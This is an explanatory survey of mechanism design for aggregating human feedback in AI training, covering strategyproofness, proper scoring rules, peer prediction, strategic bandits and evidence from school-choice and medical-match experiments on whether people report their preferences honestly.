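All these guarantees also assume that labelers don't choose their own questions. In the noiseless limit, pooled RLHF remains strategyproof when different people answer different questions, as long as their reports don't affect who gets which question. The model then follows each person with a probability that depends on the question. But if people can skip questions they care little about and answer more of the others, they can change those probabilities, and the proof no longer applies. The mix of training questions must also match the mix the model will face in use.

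Whoever chooses which answers to compare can also influence the result, even if every label is honest, because an answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. With honest reports from Ana, Ben and Chi, x has the highest count. If the comparisons include a near copy of z, x and y tie, because y beats z more often than x does. With two near copies, y wins, although it is the worst option for the group. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. The developer must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as close.

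Honest labels can still lead to a model that harms some users if most of the labels come from people with different needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users a little and badly harms those who need the money. Making the pooling method strategyproof would not fix this, because nobody in the example lied.

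## What changes when people report repeatedly or must make an effort?

A labeler who prefers warm answers to detailed ones is reporting a taste, which nobody else can ever check. A driver who tells a navigation service that a road is congested is reporting a judgement about a fact, and road sensors may later show that the driver was wrong. Machines often collect both kinds of report by asking "which of these two answers is better?", but only the driver builds up a record of accuracy. Such a record discourages lies because people who are caught lose influence afterwards, whereas repeated demonstrations that require a sacrifice discourage lies through what people give up while demonstrating.

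### Weighting people by their record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed a mechanism based on such a record. They extended it in 2026 in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. Each round has four steps:

1. The platform shows every worker the same pairs of answers, such as "Route A is congested" and "Route A is clear". For each pair, workers report a probability between 0 and 1 that the first answer is right.
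2. The platform averages the reports, giving more weight to some workers than others, and trains a language model on the result. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
3. The platform later learns which answers were right. In the 2026 paper's example, the evidence comes from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads, whose data reach other companies only after a delay.
4. The platform multiplies each worker's weight by 1 − α·(average squared error). The error is the gap between the report and the truth, which is 1 or 0, and α is a small step size.

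Squaring the error is what makes honesty pay. Consider a driver who is 60 per cent sure that a road is congested, and a cruder rule that gives full weight for an error of at most 0.2, half for an error of at most 0.5 and none otherwise. An honest report of 0.6 earns half weight if the road is congested and nothing if it's clear, or 0.3 on average. A report of 0.8 earns full weight whenever the road is congested, or 0.6 on average. With squared errors, someone whose true belief is q and who reports r expects an error of

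q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The driver can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if r = q. The honest report has an expected error of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the exaggerated one. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Since the weights from successive rounds multiply, a worker who wants the largest expected weight over the whole period should be honest in every round.

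Regret here is the extra squared error compared with always following the most accurate worker, so it measures accuracy, not social welfare. With N workers, T rounds and α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five workers, this bound averages 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 per round over 50,000.

### Rules that don't find the best worker

The median can do much worse, even if everyone is honest. If one worker is always right and the median is always far from the truth, the platform loses something in every round, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Hao and Duan (2024) add that the median isn't truthful in their setting, because labelers want their own report to be the median and so gather around a common value whatever they believe. This is consistent with the truthfulness results for one-shot medians, which concern people who want the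 outcome to be close to their favourite.

Another common approach, expectation-maximisation, estimates the truth and each worker's reliability together, without an outside check. It rewards people for agreeing with the majority. Suppose it starts by assuming that each of five workers is right 70 per cent of the time, and four say a road is congested. If the fifth says it's clear, the method gives that worker a 7 per cent chance of being right. If the fifth agrees with the others, the chance is 99 per cent. When most workers are wrong, the method can settle on their answer and discount the one accurate worker, so its regret can also grow in proportion to T.

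Hedge, a standard online learning method, does use the truth once it is known. It multiplies each worker's weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η is a step size. This isn't quite a proper scoring rule, so workers gain by exaggerating, but only slightly. If η equals the α for five workers and 500 rounds, which is about 0.053, a worker who is 80 per cent sure does best to report about 0.805. The 2026 paper proves that Hedge isn't truthful, but not that its regret grows in proportion to T. In the paper's simulations, Hedge's average regret doesn't shrink, but exaggeration this small can hardly be the reason.

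The same paper tested the mechanism with five simulated workers who answered 20 questions a round. After 500 rounds, the most accurate worker had over 90 per cent of the total weight. In a variant for platforms that can ask only one worker per round, the most accurate worker had nearly 80 per cent after 2,500 rounds. This was an easy test, because the other four workers did no better than someone who always answers 0.5.

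A second experiment trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to judge whether a radio channel was busy or idle. It used a dataset of about 500,000 transmissions and ran for 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. The score was the share of questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, so it didn't count questions that the model got wrong only after training. The mechanism scored higher than all five alternatives, and the median came second. The reports came from radio measurements, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been honest.

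### What a record can't do

If the check gives the wrong answer with probability ε, independently each time, a worker's best report moves towards 0.5 by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, someone who is 80 per cent sure should report 0.74. The bound on average regret also rises by 2ε, however long the platform runs. These results don't cover a check that always makes the same mistake.

Reputations also change slowly. Suppose a newcomer has a tenth of an established worker's weight but a squared error 0.2 lower. With the step size for five workers and 500 rounds, the newcomer needs about 215 rounds to catch up. If the platform updates weekly, as Hao and Duan suggest it might, catching up takes more than four years.

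A larger gap in the honesty proof is its assumption that workers care only about their weight. A driver may also want less traffic on their own street. If the driver answers 20 questions and falsely reports that street as congested in one of them, their weight falls by at most 0.3 per cent. In the last round, lying does not reduce the driver's influence at all, because there are no later rounds.

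When people report their tastes, no correct answer emerges later to check the reports against. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper uses customers' later experience of the model as the truth, and assumes that labelers expect customers to feel as they do. In the running example, suppose the machine asks whether z is better than y and then checks the answer with Ana, Ben or Chi at random. Chi is certain that she prefers z, but Ana and Ben both prefer y. If Chi reports 1, her expected squared error is 0.67. If she reports 1/3, it is 0.22. She gets the most weight by forecasting what the group will say, so the machine stops learning what she wants. A forecast of the group's tastes can be useful, but a platform that can check it with the customers could have asked them directly.

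### When the options are strategic

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies arms that, unlike those described so far, have interests of their own. They are people or companies, such as contractors competing for a client's work. In each round, the client hires one contractor, who privately receives some value and decides how much to pass on. The contractor can misstate this value by keeping part of it.

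Suppose one contractor produces a value of 1 per job and another produces 0.8, and the client uses a standard bandit algorithm that favours whoever has delivered more. If they compete, the better contractor can pass on slightly more than 0.8 to the client, get nearly all the work and keep about 0.2 a round. If neither passes on anything, they share the work equally and keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 a round, which is more than either would earn by competing.

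Braverman and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm with low regret against worst-case rewards, some set of arms has an approximate equilibrium in which the client's average income falls towards zero. The arms keep the work evenly divided by threatening to pass on everything if the client starts to favour a rival. The proof doesn't show that arms would find this equilibrium or that every equilibrium is bad.

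The proposed remedy resembles a second-price auction. The client asks each arm for its average value and uses a proper scoring rule to reward accurate answers. The client then hires the arm with the highest average, demands the second-highest average in every round, and stops hiring the arm if it ever pays less. Each arm has a dominant strategy, and the client earns almost 0.8 a round in the example. No mechanism can guarantee more than the second-best average. The client learns only at the start, so the mechanism fails if the arms' values change later.

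It also works less well when arms can't pass on more than they have just received. An online shop, for instance, can hide a sale from an advertiser but can't invent one. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, handle this case by trying all the arms equally often and dropping any whose reported average is clearly too low. An arm that hides its rewards therefore risks early elimination, and a bonus at the end compensates honest arms for what they could have kept. Passing on everything is then an equilibrium. The client's regret, measured against earning the second-best average throughout, grows at most like √(KT log T) for K arms, while the earlier mechanism's bound grows like T^(2/3).

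In *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025), the arms misstate their features instead of their rewards. For example, a restaurant might misdescribe its menu so that a delivery platform recommends it more often. The platform uses its experience with all the other restaurants to predict how much customers should enjoy food that fits the description. It drops the restaurant if even a cautious prediction is higher than a generous estimate of how much customers actually enjoyed the food. The method uses no payments. Honesty is approximately the best choice for each restaurant if the others are honest and their menus are similar enough to support the prediction. The guarantee can become meaningless for a restaurant that offers something unique.

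These mechanisms rely on facts about arms that don't hold for stakeholders. The client can observe how much a contractor passes on, and the platform how much customers enjoy a meal, but a machine that picks x can't observe what x is worth to Chi. An arm also cares only about being chosen and what it can keep, whereas Ana, Ben and Chi all have to live with the same option. COBRA's test requires everyone to share one reward function. If a machine used Ana's and Ben's tastes to predict Chi's, a mismatch would show only that she differs from them. A platform can also penalize a dishonest restaurant by dropping it, but a machine that ignores Chi fails someone it is supposed to serve.

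### Getting people to look

Even someone with no reason to lie may not bother to read two long answers before choosing one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) warns that annotators will save effort by answering at random if nobody monitors them. It also explains that monitoring is hard because people may legitimately prefer different answers, so a comparison usually has no true label.

One remedy is to mix in "golden" questions, whose answers the developer already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a number for the annotator's commitment to the Bradley–Terry model. The goal is to bring that number close to 1, where people answer as the model assumes. The bonus for each correct golden answer has to outweigh the effort of reading carefully. Suppose one question in ten is golden, careful readers get 95 per cent of these right, guessers get 50 per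 cent, and careful reading takes one cent's worth of a labeler's time per question. Reading carefully then raises the expected payment per question by 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5 per cent of the bonus, so the bonus must be more than about 22 cents. If labelers can recognise the golden questions, they can read those carefully and guess the rest.

Peer prediction needs no known answers, because it scores each person's report against someone else's. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a simple version that pays two people 1 each if their reports match and charges them 1 each if they don't. Suppose Jon and Kay check summaries for false statements, which half the summaries contain. A careful reader gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. If Kay is careful and honest, Jon can expect:

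| What Jon does | Chance of matching Kay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and answers honestly | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reads carefully and reverses the answer | 0.32 | −0.36 |

Jon should read carefully if he would make the effort for a reward of less than 0.36. But honesty is his best choice only if Kay is honest too, so the mechanism isn't strategyproof. If both always answer "no false statements", their answers match and they get 1 each without reading anything.

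Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, build a principal-agent model of this problem, in which one party depends on another whose work it can't fully observe. Annotators in the model choose how much effort to make and whether to answer truthfully. Manyika and colleagues want a mechanism with three properties. Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility targets equilibria like the one where Jon and Kay don't read. ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility concerns whether honesty is each person's best response, given their beliefs, when others are honest. Effort Competitiveness concerns whether the mechanism encourages people to work harder. They propose a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but so far only "hope to prove" that it has all three properties.

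An existing mechanism partly solves the first problem by paying people when their answers match on the same question and charging them when their answers match on different questions. If Jon and Kay always say "no false statements", the payment and the charge cancel. If both are careful and honest, they match 68 per cent of the time on the same summary and 50 per cent on different ones, so each earns 0.18 on average. They would earn just as much if both reversed every answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Parkes, 2016) gives a more general mechanism in which no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty always pays more than answering without looking.

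These guarantees concern average payments. If Jon gets a bonus only when his total score passes some threshold, he may prefer a riskier strategy with a lower average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that no existing mechanism naturally keeps people honest for every such way of valuing a score without strong assumptions. Turning the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize solves this, but often makes payments less sensitive to the quality of someone's work.

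Simple answers can also hide differences in degree. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) considers judges who should call an essay "high" if they rate its quality above 0.7. A judge who rates it 0.72, and knows that most essays are worse, may expect a second judge to say "low". If the judge is paid for agreeing, it is then better to say "low" too.

### Why agreement can punish minority tastes

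Jon and Kay were looking for the same fact, so each person's honest answer was more likely than not to match the other's. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) relies on a version of this condition to reward agreement on comparisons. Given everything a person privately knows, each of their truthful comparisons must be more likely to agree with a peer's than to disagree.

Chi doesn't meet this condition. If the machine compares her answer on whether y or z is better with Ana's or Ben's, she always loses 1 by being honest and gains 1 by lying. Once she lies, the record shows everyone preferring y to z, although z is worth 0.2 more to the group. Charging for matches on different questions doesn't help her. Suppose the machine shows the two options in random order and records only whether people pick the first or the second. If Chi is honest, her answers never match on the same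 question and match half the time on different ones, so she gets −0.5. She gets 0.5 if she lies. Pairing her with people who share her tastes would solve the problem, but the machine would need information about those tastes in advance.

Some peer prediction mechanisms reward answers that help to predict other people's answers, whether or not the answers agree. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this idea to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. That other participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of the probability. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium that gives participants at least as high a score as any other equilibrium. If beliefs differ within limits,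 honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the pool of participants and experts is large and varied. In one experiment, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in malicious fine-tuning, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

Scores of this kind can be fairer to minorities. When nobody knows how common a taste is, people who have it should expect it to be somewhat more common than people who lack it would. Reporting it honestly then earns the most on average, even if most people turn out to disagree. But once everyone knows that, say, 20 per cent of people like detailed answers, people can't learn anything more about others' tastes from their own. Every report then earns zero, so nobody has a reason to make an effort.

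Filtering out careless people can silence a minority in the same way. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and estimate how attentive users are from how often they choose the stronger model's answer. A user who chooses it 60 per cent of the time might be fully attentive and prefer it only 60 per cent of the time, or might always prefer it but answer attentively only 20 per cent of the time and at random otherwise. The choices alone can't distinguish the two. Cai and Li deal with this mainly by assuming that the rate at which attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer is known and the same for everyone. An attentive user who likes both models equally then looks like someone choosing at random, and the filter discards their answers.

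A developer could instead score labelers only on questions that have a right answer, not on their tastes. Chi would then have no financial reason to hide her preference for z. But labelers who could tell which questions were scored would also have no financial reason to think about their tastes when answering the others.

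## Do people report honestly when honesty is their best choice?

The incentives described so far work only if people recognise them. Under a strategyproof mechanism, Chi can't gain by lying, but she may still lie if she thinks it will help. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the assignment of school and professional training places, where thousands of people have used strategyproof mechanisms for decisions that matter to them.

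### Deferred acceptance and the Boston rule

Much of this evidence concerns deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Students rank schools, and each school has a priority order for students, which may depend on where they live. Every student first applies to their favourite school. A school with too many applicants rejects those with the lowest priority and provisionally holds the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they may displace a student it was holding. When the rejections stop, the provisional places become final.

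Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the side that applies, here the students, but not for schools that choose their own rankings. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out strategyproofness for the students because each student cares only about their own place, whereas Ana, Ben and Chi must all share the same option.

The older Boston rule makes each place final as soon as a school offers it. Suppose North, South and West have one place each. Lou prefers North, then South, then West. Mia also likes North best and has priority over Lou there. Ned likes South best, but Lou has priority over him there. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, Mia gets North and Ned gets South in the first round, which leaves Lou with West. Lou could have got South by ranking it first. Under deferred acceptance, she gets South with an honest ranking, because Ned's place there is still provisional when she applies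 and her priority gives it to her.

Families knew about such tricks. Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, quote the placement centre in Minneapolis, which advised parents to make their second and third choices "realistic", and a Florida newspaper that warned parents against aiming too high with their first. Boston replaced its rule with deferred acceptance in 2005. According to *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, the main reason for adopting deferred acceptance was to keep honest participants from being worse off for their honesty. The change removed the reward for strategic rankings, but we can't tell whether Boston's parents became honest, because nobody could observe their true preferences.

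### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning preferences. Chen and Sönmez gave 432 students at the University of Michigan a table showing what each would earn for a place at each of seven imaginary schools. One version imitated real school choice by making some schools popular with nearly everyone, and it paid a student $16 for a place at their top school and $2 for the bottom one. In the other version, the payments were random. Each student submitted one ranking under one rule, and nobody told them that honesty was their best strategy.

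The experiment also included top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule that starts everyone with a place at their local school and lets them trade. The table shows how many students ranked the schools honestly:

| Rule | Strategyproof for students? | Realistic preferences | Random preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 72% | 56% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 50% | 43% |
| Boston rule | No | 14% | 28% |

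Part of the gap comes from how Chen and Sönmez counted honest reports. Under the two strategyproof rules, they ignored errors below the student's local school, which couldn't affect the result, but under the Boston rule they usually required the whole ranking to be honest. Students also misreported in different ways. With realistic preferences, about 75 per cent of them moved their local school up the list under the Boston rule, compared with 8 per cent under deferred acceptance. Most students evidently noticed that this could help them under the Boston rule.

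Their lies also made the Boston rule look better than it was. About 71 per cent of students got the school they had ranked first, but only 28.5 per cent got the school they actually liked best. Officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used a similar rule, could report that 75 per cent of pupils had got their first choice. A developer who judges a model by how well it matches people's reported preferences could overestimate its success in the same way.

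The difference between the two strategyproof rules, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, is less reliable. In *School choice under complete information*, Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016) repeated the realistic version of the experiment but told participants everyone's preferences. Participants were then more honest under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance.

In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) tested whether parents, who make these decisions in real life, behave differently from students. They recruited 324 parents and 216 students and paid £55 for a place at the participant's top school. Only 26 per cent of parents reported honestly under deferred acceptance, close to the 22 per cent of students. Parents were honest at similar rates, 29 and 23 per cent, under two rules that people can manipulate only in ways that are hard to see.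 So a guarantee of strategyproofness made no measurable difference to honesty in this experiment. Together with the Boston results, this suggests that people misreport more when they can see a way to gain from it, and that many misreport even when they can't.

No single rate of honesty applies across settings. In the earlier experiments that Freer and colleagues review, between 16 per cent and more than 90 per cent of participants reported honestly under deferred acceptance. All these experiments gave participants a table showing exactly which outcomes they should prefer. A labeler who compares two long chatbot answers has to work out which one they prefer, so a misreport may be hard to distinguish from uncertainty.

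### Misreporting when careers are at stake

People misreport their preferences even when the stakes are high. Since 2014, most applicants for graduate study in psychology in Israel have applied through a version of deferred acceptance. Some programmes offer the same position with or without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. Almost nobody would rather study without the money, so researchers could detect some lies without knowing anyone's preferences.

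Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined 704 ranked lists submitted by applicants in 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded position in a programme that also offered funding. In 137 of them, or 19.5 per cent, the applicant ranked the unfunded position above the funded one or left the funded one out. The scholarships came with no conditions and were a mark of distinction. The largest for a master's degree was worth about $23,000 a year. The organisers kept the lists secret, and every letter and email about the match advised applicants to rank honestly.

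The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, since this method can't detect someone who ranks a less competitive programme above their favourite. Researchers can ask about such choices in surveys, but people don't always admit to them. When Hassidim and colleagues telephoned applicants after the 2015 match, they reached 53 who had misreported in the detectable way, and only 29 of them said so.

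Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 American medical graduates from 23 schools after they had submitted their ranked lists of hospital training programmes to the match, but before they learned the results. Of those included in the analysis, 17 per cent said their list was not their true order of preference. Only 5 per cent said they had ranked strategically, while 11 per cent gave another reason, often a partner, family or location. The American match isn't exactly strategyproof, because it accommodates couples and other complications, but in simulations at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could have gained by misreporting.

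Unlike people who rate a chatbot's answers, these applicants had expert advice, weeks to think and a career at stake. The raters may take less care, but they also have less reason to try a clever strategy, so their rates could be higher or lower than those in these matches.

### Why misreport when it can't help?

Some apparent misreports may reflect preferences that the researcher left out. A doctor who ranks a hospital near her husband's job first, and then says this wasn't her "true" order, might only mean that it differs from her professional preferences. Rees-Jones therefore treats the 5 per cent who called their ranking strategic as the clearer evidence of a mistake. The Israeli lists are harder to explain this way. Hassidim and colleagues found little support in their surveys for the idea that applicants leave out a scholarship to avoid the disappointment of not getting it.

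Other misreports are harmless. Strategyproofness guarantees only that honesty is at least as good as lying, so someone with no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by leaving it off their list. Hassidim and colleagues analysed the consequences of 130 applicants' misreports and found that between 3 and 10 of those applicants lost a scholarship as a result. The lack of consequences could explain omissions, since a shorter list takes a little less effort. It is a weaker explanation for the 73 lists that ranked the unfunded version above the funded one, since the honest order would have taken no more work.

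People who expect to do badly seem to misreport more. Applicants whom no programme wanted were more than twice as likely to misreport their preference for funding. To find out whether low expectations cause this, Hassidim and colleagues looked at an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, in which participants ranked four cash prizes after learning their randomly assigned priority. Those with the lowest priority were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than those with the highest. Some of them had little to lose, because whoever chooses last gets the remaining prize whatever their ranking. But on average, each misreport cost the participant $0.21, compared with an average profit of about $0.64 per round.

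Distrust may also explain some misreports, and people have had grounds for it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) notes that the American medical match once wrongly told applicants that honesty was in their interest. The matching procedure then had hospitals propose to applicants, so the guarantee didn't cover applicants. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auction. Hassidim and colleagues also cite interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans. Many had heard the advice to rank schools honestly, but few trusted it. In Israel, only three of the applicants surveyed blamed misunderstanding or mistrust of the system for their misreports. However, the callers said they represented the system's administrators, so applicants who distrusted the system might not have told them.

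Misunderstanding probably explains more of the misreports than these few admissions suggest, because people who misunderstand a rule rarely know it. In an anonymous survey after the 2014 match, 18 per cent of respondents said there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, even though the question included a statement that there was none. Most of them couldn't explain why. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) found that 88 of 140 students at one US medical school expected their own competitiveness to influence their rankings at least moderately. Considering one's chances makes sense under plurality voting or the Boston rule, and people may apply the same idea where it no longer holds.

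Explaining the procedure isn't enough to correct the mistake, because people can follow each step without seeing why honesty is best. In Freer and colleagues' experiment, 88 per cent of participants passed a quiz on the rules, and those who did better on a reasoning test were less honest. In the Israeli and American matches, by contrast, weaker candidates misreported more. The groups differed in too many ways to tell whether ability itself affects honesty.

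A designer can also limit the damage from misreports. Freer and colleagues found that misreports under deferred acceptance never benefited the person who made them and rarely changed the result. Similarly, Ana couldn't move the median by exaggerating how long the household robot should spend in the kitchen. But a developer who later averaged the same data, including her exaggerated report, would get the wrong answer.

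### Making honesty obvious

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) asks what would let people see that honesty is best without working through what everyone else might do. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a person could first depart from it, the worst possible result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if everyone has such a strategy, whatever their preferences.

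If you value an item at $10 in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding $10 is your best strategy, but it isn't obviously best. A bid of $10 might lose, while a bid of $11 might win the item for $5. To see that $11 is no better, you have to notice that a bid of $10 would also have won the item for $5. In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. While the price is below $10, dropping out gets you nothing, and staying in until $10 can't lose you money. Above $10, staying in can't make you a profit. You can therefore see that dropping out at $10 is best without considering what others might bid.

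Li tested both versions with groups of four students. Over the last five of ten rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $4.99 with sealed bids and $1.77 with a clock. A similar comparison used the four cash prizes. The result differed from the one honest rankings would have given in 36 per cent of games when participants submitted rankings and a computer picked for them in order of priority, and in 7 per cent when they took turns picking a prize. In a single-round version with 404 new participants and prizes worth twelve times as much, the figures were 40 and 8 per cent.

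Obviousness may not account for all of these large improvements. Bidders in the clock auction could see how many rivals remained, and people picking in turn could see which prizes were left. Everyone also knew what each prize was worth to them. Taking turns wouldn't help a labeler who is unsure which of two answers is better.

### Which mechanisms could be obviously strategyproof?

Whether a mechanism meets Li's definition can depend on the order of events. Suppose the machine draws one person at random and follows their choice. If it draws Ana first and then asks her, naming x is obviously best, because she gets whatever she names. If it asks all three people before the draw, naming x could still get her z if someone else is drawn, and naming y could still get her x. Ordinary RLHF has this problem even in the noiseless case where it is strategyproof, because it collects everyone's labels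 before any of them takes effect. But drawing first gives the machine no information about the people it didn't draw.

Majority voting is not obviously strategyproof when there are at least three voters. If Ana votes for x, y may still win, and if she votes for y, x may still win. Asking people one at a time doesn't help, because the first vote never settles the result. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that, for options along a line and at least three people, no procedure can make the median obviously strategyproof either. If the rule must also pick the option everyone likes best whenever they share a favourite, the only obviously strategyproof rules are combinations of taking the lowest favourite, taking the highest, and letting one person decide.

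The household robot could use the lowest favourite as its share of time in the kitchen. A dial showing that share would rise slowly from zero until someone stopped it. Ana wants 0.6, so she should wait when the dial shows 0.1. Stopping would give her 0.1, while waiting until 0.6 would give her a share between 0.1 and 0.6. This makes honesty the obvious choice, but it would give complete control to the most extreme person, the one who wants the least kitchen time. Ben would stop the dial at 0.2 even if a hundred other people wanted 0.6.

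A clock auction works well when there is one item to sell. The VCG mechanism for x, y and z is harder to simplify. With sealed reports, Chi could get y by being honest if Ana and Ben report one way, and z without paying by lying if they report another way. Li notes that when a seller has several items, there may be no obviously strategyproof mechanism that achieves the best possible welfare. If the items are substitutes and people's values are independent, however, there is always an obviously strategyproof mechanism that achieves at least half of that welfare on average.

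Costly demonstrations are more promising. The perverse mechanism that picked z whenever Ana showed x, and x whenever she didn't, gave her the strongest possible incentive to lie. A demonstration weight of β = 4 kept her honest even then, so it is enough to make honesty obviously best for her under any mechanism. Ben and Chi need lower weights. None of them has to understand or trust the machine's rule, because the effect of their own demonstration outweighs anything the machine might do.

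Deferred acceptance is generally not obviously strategyproof. Li reports that with some school priorities, no procedure can make it so, and proves the same for top trading cycles with three or more people. A school system could make honesty the obvious best choice by letting families choose in turn, but it would have to ignore that different schools give priority to different children.

### People who try to train an algorithm

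Recommendation systems provide evidence about people who know that a machine is learning from them. In the music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues first asked participants to listen as they normally would, then gave them one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. These brief hints were enough to produce the differences in button use described earlier. Even older participants, who might be expected to be less aware of algorithms, showed signs of strategic behaviour.

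In the survey afterwards, some people said they used private browsing to keep certain choices out of their record, or kept separate accounts for different moods. Many others said they didn't want to manipulate their recommendations. Cen and colleagues point out that a platform can't easily tell these groups apart, because the same "like" can mean that someone enjoyed a song or that they want more songs like it.

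So a developer who explains, even briefly, how ratings affect a model could change the ratings. If the mechanism is strategyproof, the explanation might make people more honest, but the school-choice evidence suggests that many would not believe it or understand why it was true. If the mechanism rewards exaggeration, the explanation could teach people to exaggerate.

Cen and colleagues' participants were each training their own recommendations. Someone rating a shared chatbot, by contrast, may have a reason to mislead the algorithm, but may also expect one rating among millions to make no difference. Hillel and colleagues' experiment showed that one user's ratings can change a small language model, but it did not show that ordinary users would try to change one. Researchers could test this directly by assigning people conflicting preferences over a shared model's answers, as Chen and Sönmez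 did with schools, and varying what they tell participants about how the model learns.

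## Which assumptions fail in richer models and real institutions?

Experimenters can give people fixed preferences, a short list of options, one identity each and a rule that runs once. Guarantees of honesty depend on simplifications like these, which rarely hold in real systems. The first concerns how a machine describes what people want.

### Preferences that the features miss

Feature matching, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs and voting by issues all assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose Ana wants the household robot to spend half of every day in the kitchen, but the only recorded feature is the robot's average share of time there. A robot that stays in the kitchen all Monday and avoids it all Tuesday matches her average of 0.5 without giving her what she wants on either day. Adding the square of each day's share as a feature would distinguish the two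 patterns, because the square averages 0.25 in her demonstration and 0.5 in the robot's behaviour.

Developers can often repair the linearity assumption by choosing suitable features, because rewards need to be linear only in those features. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that their guarantees are exact if a developer freezes a model's internal representation of answers and trains only a linear layer on top. If training also changes the representation, or the features omit something people care about, the guarantees apply only to an approximation. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the size of the approximation error to future work.

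Describing each answer in more detail can't capture preferences about how answers fit together. Suppose Ben wants a chatbot to treat two similar requests alike, but doesn't mind whether it helps with both or refuses both. He should vote to refuse the second request if the other votes lead the chatbot to refuse the first, and to help if they lead it to help. His best vote depends on how others vote, so voting by issues is no longer strategyproof.

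The median also works only if the machine can adjust each feature independently. Hugo and Iris's two answers don't meet this condition, because each extra unit of detail comes with two fewer units of warmth, so labelers could again gain by trading detail against warmth.

### Actions with unexpected results

Demonstrations that require a sacrifice are evidence of people's preferences only if people know what their actions will do. In their December 2020 model, Fickinger and colleagues assume that the probabilities of moving from one state to another are known. Suppose Ana wants x and believes that the left-hand door leads there, but it leads to z. She walks through that door however large the demonstration weight β is, and the machine records a demonstration of z.

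With a large β, Ana still acts on her beliefs, but the machine must now infer both what she believed and what she wanted. Seeing her turn back at once would help. Manipulation is also harder for people who don't know the transition probabilities, since the polynomial-time exploit uses those probabilities to plan a misleading path. Fickinger and colleagues prove no results for unknown dynamics and call for work on more general settings.

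### Preferences that people don't know, or that change

In the bandit game of July 2020, people know what every arm is worth to them. Someone still learning this may pull an arm to try it, and the machine could wrongly count that pull as a vote. Chan and colleagues showed that a machine can help one such person by sometimes pulling every arm itself. With several people, this exploration leaves the others worse off. Each time the machine pulls y so that Ana can learn whether she likes it, Chi gets 0.05 instead of the 0.3 she would get from x.

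Preferences can also vary from day to day. Suppose that on a bad day Ana values x, y and z at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. If everyone reports honestly to the adding machine, the totals are 0.95, 1.0 and 1.05, so z wins. Ana's change of mind about x and y is enough to cause this, even though she ranks z last on both good days and bad days.

Strategyproofness wouldn't solve this problem, because it covers only the preferences people have when they report. Averaging Ana's reports over several weeks would smooth out passing moods but not a lasting change, and the designer would still have to decide whether her old or new preferences should count. That decision is harder if the machine influences its users' tastes. Landolt and colleagues collect comparisons partly because people often find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to state a value, but a comparison made on a bad day still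 reflects that day's mood.

### Learning that never stops

The bandit guarantee covers a machine that acts once, after people have finished demonstrating. Fickinger and colleagues note that manipulation becomes possible again if the machine acts for as long as people demonstrated. Lengthening both phases can't restore the guarantee, because the possible gain from lying then grows as fast as the guaranteed loss.

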